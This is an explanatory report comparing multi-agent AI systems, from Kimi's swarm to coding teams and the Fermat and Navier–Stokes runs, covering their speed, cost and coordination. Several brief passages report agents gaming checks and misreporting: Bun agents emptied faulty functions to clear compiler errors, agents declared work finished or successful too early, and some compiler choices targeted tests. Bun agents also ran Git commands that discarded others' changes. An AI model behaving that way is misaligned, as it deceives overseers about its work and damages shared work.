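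On WideSearch, a benchmark of tasks that require collecting many pieces of information from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0 and a single agent 72.7. The score, item-level F1, combines the share of required items an agent found with the share of its submitted items that were correct. Here too, the single agent failed whenever its context overflowed. The swarm had a larger lead, 58.3 to 41.6, on Moonshot's in-house test, which includes tasks such as reading over 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words. Moonshot designed those tasks to stress a swarm's abilities, so the results show what it can do in favorable conditions.

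### The gain in speed

Moonshot's claim that a swarm is up to 4.5 times as fast comes from WideSearch. The Kimi Team compared how long the swarm and the single agent took to reach a series of target scores, measuring time in multiples of a common baseline. At the easiest target, a score of 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 and the swarm about 0.6, so the swarm was 3 times as fast. At the hardest, 70%, the single agent took over 7.0 and the swarm about 1.6, so the swarm was about 4.5 times as fast.

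This comparison is more informative than one of tokens per second because it holds the quality of the result equal, though the number of tokens can differ. It is also unclear whether the speedup was measured in elapsed time. The technical report refers to execution time, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the post announcing the model, describes the same 3 to 4.5 times as a reduction in critical steps, "translating to" a similar reduction in time. If the Kimi Team counted steps, the real speedup depends on whether a step takes as long in a swarm as in a single agent. The post also mentions an 80% reduction in runtime in internal evaluations, which would be a fivefold speedup, but doesn't say which tasks were involved.

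Users pay more for a swarm's speed. Moonshot AI warns in *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the later K2.6 version, that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. A swarm may still be a cheaper way to save time than Anthropic's Fast mode, which cost six times the standard price per token for Opus 4.6, but only on tasks that divide as easily as a wide search. Fast mode also speeds up the parts of a task that have to be done in order.

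### What changed in later Kimi models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* (April 2026) raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot has not disclosed how it changed the training data or methods, according to *The Batch*'s article *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, so it is hard to tell whether better training made the larger swarms possible. Moonshot still advertises a 4.5-times speedup for K2.6, the same as with 100 subagents.

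Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which introduced the next model in July 2026, gives no swarm score for BrowseComp, but a single K3 agent did better than either of the earlier swarms.

| Model | One agent, history never cut | One agent, history cut when too long | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | – |

The swarm's advantage over an agent that manages its history was about the same in K2.5 and K2.6, at 3.5 and 3.1 points, even though K2.6 could start three times as many subagents. Managing the history added 14.3 points for K2.5 but only 0.8 for K3. K3 has a context window of a million tokens, about four times as large as K2.5's, so its history rarely needs cutting. The larger window is probably not the only reason for the smaller gain, because K3 is also a much stronger model and scores above 90 leave little room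 for improvement.

If this continues, limited window size will become a weaker reason to use a team for this kind of question, but the time saved by working in parallel does not depend on window size. Moonshot still uses subagents with K3 for large jobs, such as an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents running at once.

### How far this is live coordination

K2.5's subagents cannot talk to each other. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* listed direct communication between them among the features the company had yet to add. It also presented their independence as an advantage, because agents that do not see each other's opinions are less likely to fall into groupthink.

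Information can still pass between subagents through the lead. In one of the Kimi Team's examples, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, stored in 32 files. The lead started 32 subagents, one for each file, and each saved a timeline and a list of key moments. The lead read all 32 analyses, picked the best scenes, and started nine more subagents to cut the clips, which they could do only because of what the first 32 had found.

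By the definition used for live coordination, the swarm coordinates between stages but not within them. On BrowseComp, the lead has at most 15 steps, so findings can pass from one group of subagents to the next at most 14 times. Within a stage, one subagent may find the decisive clue after 10 steps, but the lead cannot use it until the slowest subagent reports. Meanwhile, the others may continue for up to 90 more steps, following ideas the clue has made pointless. More frequent stages would spread findings sooner, but each one adds a step for the lead and another wait for the slowest subagent.

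Epoch AI's prediction has therefore only partly come true. Moonshot's lead agent learned in training how many subagents to start and what to ask of them, whereas Anthropic had written those instructions into a prompt. But Moonshot's engineers still decided which agents can communicate with each other, and the subagents weren't trained in teamwork. K2.6 loosened the structure somewhat with Claw Groups, a research preview in which people and agents running different models work in a shared space. The agents share intermediate results, and the lead reassigns a task if an agent fails or stalls.

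A practical reason to keep the structure simple was that agents were, as Anthropic put it in its 2025 post, "not yet great" at coordinating with each other in real time. In August 2026, researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team still found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear response, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. Kimi's delegation tool fits the request-and-response pattern.

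Search also needs less coordination than most kinds of work. As Epoch AI points out, Claude Research's subagents do not alter a shared environment, so one subagent's search cannot interfere with another's. The worst problem is usually that two of them look up the same thing. Agents that edit the same program can undo or break each other's work, and a lead agent that receives their results only when they finish may detect the damage too late.

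## Agent teams that write software: Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's SQLite rebuild

Most programmers use Git, a version control tool, when several people are changing one program at once. Each person edits a private copy of the code and saves changes in batches called commits. Git can combine commits from different people unless two of them changed the same lines. In that case there is a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what to keep. The first large teams of coding agents also used Git, and they had other problems besides merge conflicts.

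### Sixteen agents and one repository

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a February 2026 project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a chip. The team wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of chips and passes 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

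There was no lead agent, and the agents sent each other no messages. Each ran in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, and worked on its own copy of a shared Git repository. To claim a task, an agent added a lock file, a text file named after the task, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second file and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its lock file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. After each task, a script started a new session with an empty history, so the agents kept notes in the repository on progress and failed approaches.

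No lead assigned work, so the tests largely determined what the agents did next, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. Left alone, an agent would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that the team still covered everything.

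Programs built with the compiler run slower than those built with GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 chips. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed the code and found a competent textbook design, with some choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at working in general. He also noticed that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, so the agents had a common design before most of the parallel work began.

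Carlini did not give the same task and budget to a single agent, so it is unclear how much the team helped. According to *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, the experiment proves capability but does not prove that 16 agents should be the default.

### One bug for sixteen agents

At first the work was easy to divide, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task, so lock files could not help much. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes.

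Carlini made the task divisible again by using GCC as a trusted reference. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the script could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause.

For example, suppose Claude's compiler mistranslates 50 of 2,000 files. If it compiles all of them, every agent sees the same first crash. If each agent tests a random 40 files, it will have one faulty file on average, and two agents will usually have different ones. When there is just one faulty file, the agent can find it in about six builds by halving the suspect files after each build. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding those pairs took further work.

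The share of a task that can run in parallel, p in Amdahl's law, is therefore not always fixed by the task. The kernel bugs had to be fixed one after another only because each one hid the next, and a better test let agents work on most of them in parallel. But this kind of test needs a working compiler to compare against, and most new programs have no such reference.

A later project used compiler errors to divide work among agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust over 11 days. A first reorganization of the translated code left about 16,000 compiler errors. A script ran the compiler on each package, grouped the errors by file and assigned them to agents. For each batch, one agent wrote fixes, two reviewed them and another applied the corrections.

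At first, Sumner's agents got in each other's way because they shared working folders and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded everyone's uncommitted changes. He banned those commands. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones instead of fixing them, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

### Two days of writing in two weeks

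Carlini's agents wrote 140 million output tokens in two weeks, or about 116 tokens per second for the whole team and 7 per agent. At 50 tokens per second each, the 16 agents could have written that much in about two days. The other twelve days would then have gone to reading, running tests, compiling and any idle time. Doubling every agent's writing speed would have saved about one day out of fourteen, or a little more if some of the reading also got faster.

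Output was also a small part of the bill. At the standard Opus 4.6 price of $25 per million, 140 million output tokens cost $3,500, less than a fifth of the total. The rest paid for text the agents read. Output was an even smaller share in the Bun project, which Willison (2026) reports used 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion new input tokens and 72 billion input tokens read from the cache, at an estimated cost of $165,000. Throughput per user counts only output tokens, which were less than 1% of the Bun project's total.

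Neither figure would have shown Sumner the problem with his disk. He had forgotten to raise its speed limit, and one slow search command could freeze reading and writing for minutes, however fast the model was.

### Why Cursor gave up on equal peers

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also began with equal agents and locks. Its researcher Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that this had failed. The agents used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and update their status. An agent had to hold a lock to change the file, but some held the lock too long or never released it, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

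Carlini's locks caused much less trouble, probably because each covered only one task. An agent that held one for hours kept the others away from only that task. Cursor's lock covered the file that every agent needed to find work, so one agent that held it too long could delay the other nineteen.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which lets every agent read the file freely but rejects an agent's change if another agent has altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but with no agent in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts of the project. Carlini's agents may have avoided this problem because they could see from failing tests what still needed doing, though the two teams also used different models.

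Cursor responded by separating planning from coding, which took several attempts. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a first version in which a planner wrote the whole plan, a lead agent gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. A round couldn't end until its slowest worker finished, as in Kimi's Agent Swarm. Cursor then had one agent both plan and supervise, but it had too many jobs at once and sometimes stopped launching workers or declared the project finished too early.

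In the version Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker carries out one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task. A planner can act on each report as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the slowest worker.

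Hundreds of these agents spent about a week building a web browser, writing over a million lines of code and making up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor has since called the browser a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Two decisions helped the swarm keep up its pace. Cursor removed an "integrator" agent that had checked all work before merging it, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, since a single typo could send many agents to fix the same line. Near the end of his project, Carlini instead added stricter checks because new features kept breaking old ones.

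The disk also slowed the agents down, as it had in the Bun project. Hundreds of them compiled the browser at once, reading and writing many gigabytes a second. In a later run, the program was split into smaller packages, and the agents spent far less time waiting for compilation and worked several times as fast.

Cursor had tried a single agent before it built the swarm. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a plan for the browser and then repeatedly lost track of it or reported success too early. But this was an informal trial with an earlier model and a far smaller budget than the swarm's, so it is weak evidence that the job needed hundreds of agents.

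### The old and new swarms on SQLite

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared this first swarm with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and could not see the original code, its tests or a working copy. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a test suite the agents did not know about, which contains millions of database queries with known answers.

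With Grok 4.5 in every role, the new swarm passed 80% of the suite in four hours, with fewer than 1,000 merge conflicts. Cursor had to pause the old swarm before the end of its second hour, when it had more than 70,000 conflicts. The old swarm had also made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new one in the same time, so ranking the two by commits would have put the worse one first. Both ran the same model, so the price per token was the same and the speed of each stream was presumably similar.

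The old design can avoid conflicts on this scale. Willison quotes Lin as saying in January that most of the browser swarm's commits had no conflicts because the planners divided the work well. In the old SQLite run, the planners divided the work poorly. That run produced 54 packages, including three separate attempts at the SQL component, and 1,173 agents edited the same file, which alone had 7,771 conflicts. The new run settled early on nine packages, and its most contested file had 47 conflicts.

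Cursor changed several things between the two swarms. The new planners make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two of their subplanners decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference that the compiler checks. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the outcome reaches the affected code through the references. When workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. This agent resembles the integrator that Cursor had removed, but it handles only conflicts, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

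Another change lets a worker flag a file that is getting too many edits. The system then blocks new commits to that file while an outside agent splits it up. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system, which has peaked at about 1,000 commits per second. The new Grok run needed far less capacity, since it made only about eight commits a minute in its first two hours.

The new swarm outscored the old one with every mix of models. After four hours, the new runs had passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All the new runs later reached 100%. With Fable 5 as planner, the old swarm eventually reached 100% too, but it had 64,305 lines of core database code, compared with the new swarm's 9,908.

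The comparison is fairly good evidence that coordination made the difference, because the models, task and time budget were the same. It can't show which change mattered most, because Cursor introduced them together. Cursor also chose a task the old swarm had already struggled with, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would on a random project. A perfect score doesn't mean the database is finished. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside analysis, notes that the test suite doesn't cover crash recovery, heavy simultaneous use or the locks that stop two programs from changing the same file at once.

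### What each mix of models cost

The new design lets planners and workers run on different models. Lin's post gives the costs of the cheapest and most expensive of the four main runs, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* adds the other costs from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Workers | Cost | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
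| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 "solo" | – | $5,153 | graded only informally |
| Fable 5 "solo" | – | $20,057 | graded only informally |

The last two rows can't serve as the missing single-agent control. Cursor says it ran these models "on their own", which could mean one agent or a swarm with one model in every role, since Lin also describes the GPT-5.5 swarm as GPT-5.5 "alone". Cursor also draws no conclusions about the quality of the results.

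In the cheapest run, the Composer workers handled most of the tokens for $411, and the Opus planners cost the remaining $928. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers alone cost $9,373. The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to the models' prices, but judging by its token totals, most of the saving on the whole run came from using fewer tokens. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, which works out at 72 cents per million, and the Opus–Composer run used 2.6 billion, at 52 cents per million. At GPT-5.5's average price, the Opus–Composer run would still have cost only about $1,870.

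Price mattered more among the workers, whose costs differed by a factor of 23. Lin reports that workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The GPT-5.5 workers therefore used between four and eight times as many tokens as the Composer workers, and each token cost roughly three to six times as much.

The two runs with Composer workers also show why the planner's price per token is a poor guide to the total cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it wrote much shorter plans. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and the run cost two-thirds more. The shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, but with one reported run per mix of models, the difference could also be chance.

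### Why cheap workers were good enough

Lin's explanation is that only a few steps in a large project need the best model, mainly dividing up the work at the start and making the major design decisions. Once a planner has done this and written explicit instructions, a cheaper model only has to follow them. Like Kimi's subagents, each worker also needs only its own part of the job in its context. The Rust compiler and the reviewing agents catch some of the remaining mistakes.

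Another reason is that Composer 2.5 is cheap but capable. According to The Decoder, it scores about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor's result therefore shows that a swarm doesn't need expensive workers, but not that it could manage with less capable ones.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested a cheaper and weaker model as the worker, and included the single-agent control that Cursor's study lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol led subagents running GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token. On 30 programming tasks where agents could compare their work with a working copy of the program, the mixed team passed 74.0% of the hidden tests for $6.08 a task, while a single Sol agent passed 76.2% for $5.69. On 30 tasks with only a written specification, the team passed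 65.3% for $5.12 and the single agent 67.7% for $3.02.

The differences in score are small compared with the variation between repeated runs on the same task, which averaged about 7 points. The Luna subagents also used a lower reasoning setting than Sol, and the programs took around half an hour to build, so cheap workers might do better on a project the size of SQLite. Lyu and colleagues also ran teams of only Sol agents, which cost $18.32 a task on the first set and passed 77.4% of the tests. Using cheaper workers cut that cost by two-thirds, much as it did for Cursor, but the team still cost more than one good agent working alone.

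## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized twice, by dozens of agents and by 1,000

Carlini's agents could divide up the bugs in the Linux kernel only after he gave them a trusted compiler to compare against. Mathematics written for a proof checker has a similar test for every piece, so it suits large teams. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, a team of 1,000 agents wrote another in 28.7 hours. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the speedup came from writing faster and how much from having less to write, but much besides the size of the team changed between them.

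### Lean and formal proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic explains in its account of the August run that the rewriting is the hard part. Mathematicians skip obvious steps and cite earlier papers, but a formal proof must include every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics that someone has already formalized.

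Both teams wrote in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In most languages, a type marks what kind of thing a value is, such as a number or text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof is a value of that type. Lean accepts a proof if its type matches the statement. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and other proofs can then use the statement provisionally.

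An agent can build on a theorem that another agent is still proving, because it needs only the statement. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them to know they are valid. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics.

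### A shared graph of statements

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues had built. Peng is a member of DAPLab and also works at Anthropic.

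Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof and links it to the smaller statements its proof relies on. The links form a graph without loops, since with a loop two theorems could each be used to prove the other. Agents use the graph to find statements that still need a proof. Each statement also has a plain-language description so agents can search for an existing result before writing a new one.

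Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about high-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. A short proof derives the theorem from four smaller statements that it assumes. Each statement becomes a separate task, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once agents have proved all four. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a finished proof can't go out of date. If a statement is false, an agent can post a disproof. In this project, one agent disproved a statement that lacked a boundary condition, and the agent that had proposed it posted a corrected version.

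Agents usually edit a shared set of files instead. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it. Earlier swarms also had to pass all their changes through a single merge queue, which became their bottleneck. Prove2Me avoids this by compiling each proof separately, against only the statements it uses.

The graph also shortens the critical path. If theorem B depends on theorem A, agents can prove both at the same time once they have written the two statements. At the end of the August run, at 10 pm on August 17, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked as proved everything that depended on it, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem.

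A false statement can waste the work on everything that depends on it, so the agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one reviewer missed a false lemma on the last day, and another agent caught it by computing a case that the reviewer had argued without computing. On day 9, the agents found a false statement in one branch, corrected it and finished the branch in less than three hours.

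### Eleven days in August

The run began early on August 7. The humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by day 2, more than 10,000 by day 6 and about 30,300 by the end. The final proof uses 29,511 of them. Like the model in the SquidAgent study, the agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take "1–3 weeks", and they finished it that evening.

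The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. That is about 460 tokens per line of the proof. If a line takes 20 tokens to write, the finished proof is about 4% of the output. The rest would be reasoning, failed proofs, reviews and messages.

Some of the length came from how Prove2Me divides the work. About 2.5 million lines are boilerplate that the system generated to keep each proof's settings fixed. Claude's later assessment, which Anthropic published, also found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The agents could work without waiting for each other partly because they proved many small results more than once.

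Prove2Me marked a theorem "proved" after testing its proof only against the statements it used, so the full result still needed checking. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. It then ran two outside checking tools. One of them, nanoda, is an independent rewrite of Lean's core, which helps guard against faults in Lean itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one such fault, a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. Measuring the time until the answer was accepted would add a day or two to the 11 days.

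Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human project to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the proof himself and looked for signs of cheating. He considers a trick extremely unlikely. He notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this was the last theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

More than the platform changed between failure and success, contrary to the conclusion of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The successful run also used a new harness, the program that runs the agents, and about 7% of its non-boilerplate lines came from the failed attempts. But the platform explanation fits what went wrong, because the agents had lost track of the project and the graph gave them an up-to-date record of it.

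Smaller projects on Prove2Me are similarly hard to interpret. In one, 6 agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days to formalize a textbook. An earlier swarm of 30,000 agents, working without the platform, wrote 130,000 lines for a different textbook in 7 days. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the newer projects had both stronger models and a better harness, so their data can't separate their effects.

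### A thousand agents in November

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the repeat as a "toy experiment" to see whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The team had one lead and 999 helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, told the helpers to expect work from the lead, and left the rest of the organization to the agents.

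The agents shared their proofs through a Git repository, where each agent had its own branch and a grader checked each submission to the main version. They used a Postgres database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Postgres can process many changes at once without letting two agents claim the same task, which Cursor's single lock file had failed to do with only twenty agents.

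Anthropic had earlier tried running the whole team on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them. As in the Bun and Cursor projects, the bottleneck was the computer that ran the agents' tools, so faster text generation would not have helped. In the final run, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

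The team finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as in August and a proof one-seventh as long.

### Splitting the ninefold speedup

The August run lasted 11 days, or 950,400 seconds, and the November run lasted 103,320 seconds. Each run's total throughput is its output tokens divided by its time.

| | August | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | – |
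| Time to result | 264 hours | 28.7 hours | 9.2 times as fast |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion | a third |
| Total throughput | about 6,300/s | about 19,400/s | 3.1 times as high |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | a seventh |

Since time is tokens divided by total throughput, the speedup is the product of two ratios:

speedup = (tokens in August / tokens in November) × (throughput in November / throughput in August) ≈ 3 × 3.1 ≈ 9.2

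The job would have taken about 86 hours with the higher throughput alone, and 88 with fewer tokens alone. Total throughput therefore reflects only about a third of the improvement, and a benchmark that fixes the number of tokens in advance, as AgentX does, would not have measured the rest.

The number of lines is a poor substitute for the number of tokens. The November proof is a seventh as long as the other but took a third as many tokens, so its agents wrote more than twice as many tokens per finished line.

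In November, each agent wrote an average of about 2 million tokens, or 19 per second over the whole run. Unlike throughput per user, this average includes the time when an agent wrote nothing. If agents wrote at 50 tokens per second, the average agent spent about 11 of the 28.7 hours writing. It would have spent the rest reading, running Lean, and waiting for work or for the safety classifier that checked every command before it ran. Doubling the writing speed would save about five and a half hours if the agents on the critical path were typical. Those agents may have been much busier than average, in which case doubling the speed would save more.

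Total throughput rose much less than the number of agents. If the August team had 50 members, they averaged about 126 tokens per second each, more than six times the November rate. That is high for agents that also have to wait for Lean, so the August team may have been larger, but even with 100 members the average would have been 63. The drop may have occurred because the 1,000 agents had only 60 statements to prove, or about 17 agents per statement. Many could have had little to do until someone divided the statements further.

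The second run was also cheaper. The Next Web estimates that the August output would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the newer model at $40 per million, so the second run's 2 billion tokens would cost $80,000. Neither figure includes the tokens the agents read, which accounted for most of the cost in Carlini's project.

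### What else changed between the runs

The November agents ran a better model, an early version of Fable 5.2, while the August agents ran an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. A stronger model should need fewer failed attempts and find shorter proofs, which could explain much of the saving in tokens. The change of model could also explain some of the higher throughput, because Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. If the November model was the full 30% faster than the August one, the larger team and everything else would account for a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.1.

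The agents also started with 47 proved lemmas from the August proof. Their share of the 29,511 theorems is tiny, but it is a poor measure of the work saved because a single lemma can depend on hundreds of others. The lemmas could explain part of the drop in tokens and, if Martin's comparison excludes them, part of the drop in length.

The list of 60 statements, made up of the final theorem and 59 intermediate steps, was probably a bigger advantage. It came with the definitions the statements use and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. The August agents had to work out such statements themselves, and some of their early versions were false. The November team could skip much of that work and start on many parts of the proof at once, so the list could explain both the fewer tokens and the shorter critical path. It also gave every agent the same reliable outline, which is part of what Prove2Me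 does. The second run's success is therefore weak evidence that agents can organize a project of this size without help. A team looking for a new proof, like the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, has no finished proof to take such a list from.

The absence of a researcher can't easily explain the speedup, since advice on priorities should help a team if it has any effect. It matters mainly because the November agents didn't need such advice, though the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to continue. Leaving out Prove2Me could have made the proof shorter, because agents working in one repository can reuse each other's small lemmas instead of copying them. But removing the boilerplate and word-for-word copies from the August proof would still leave about 8 million lines, more than four times the length of the November proof.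 Most of the difference in length must have come from something else, such as the better model or the head start.

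## The Navier–Stokes proof: about 10,000 agents on one problem

The teams that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked from an existing proof. In September 2026, OpenAI put a much larger team on an unsolved problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) proves that one can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, the force acting on it is smooth and its energy stays finite.

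Any flow satisfies the equations if one can choose the force freely, so the difficulty is keeping the force smooth while the flow develops a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, but the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner column. Small pulses around the column cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

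### Groups, variants and transfers

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI researchers heard a rumor that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. The researchers set agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents used an internal model that was still in training, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could send messages within their group.

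The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the search covered both possible answers. The final proof establishes C and D.

OpenAI also gave its agents some problems it considered easier. One was the same question for the unforced Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force acting on it. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. They then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

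The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and turn them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, so the time to result was about 105 hours.

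The agents therefore coordinated live within each group, but the groups worked separately until the staff stepped in. The staff and Codex did for the groups roughly what Kimi's lead agent does for its subagents between stages. They also decided to move agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising, which may have been the most important decision about how to divide the work.

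### A century of writing in 88 hours

OpenAI says the agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in resolving Navier–Stokes. Over 88 hours, that is a total throughput of about 410,000 tokens per second for a single "user", or about 41 tokens per second for each of the 10,000 agents. One agent writing at that speed would need about a century to produce as much text.

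The average per agent is a rough estimate. The 130 billion tokens may include output from other groups that worked on Navier–Stokes. If the successful group wrote only half of them, its agents averaged about 20 tokens per second. The group may also have reached full size late. If the Euler run started at launch, the agents were transferred at least 50 hours in, leaving at most 38 hours. To write all 130 billion tokens in 38 hours, 10,000 agents would have had to average 95 tokens per second.

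With that caution, the average is higher than in the large projects described earlier:

| Run | Agents | Total throughput | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 116/s | 7/s |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 19,400/s | 19/s |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 410,000/s | 41/s |

The models differed, but the ranking makes sense if agents looking for a proof spend more time thinking and less time waiting for tools. If the internal model wrote 50 tokens per second on each stream, its agents would have been writing for 72 of the 88 hours, and doubling the speed would have saved up to 36 hours. Throughput per user probably mattered much more here than in the C compiler project, where doubling it would have saved about one day in fourteen.

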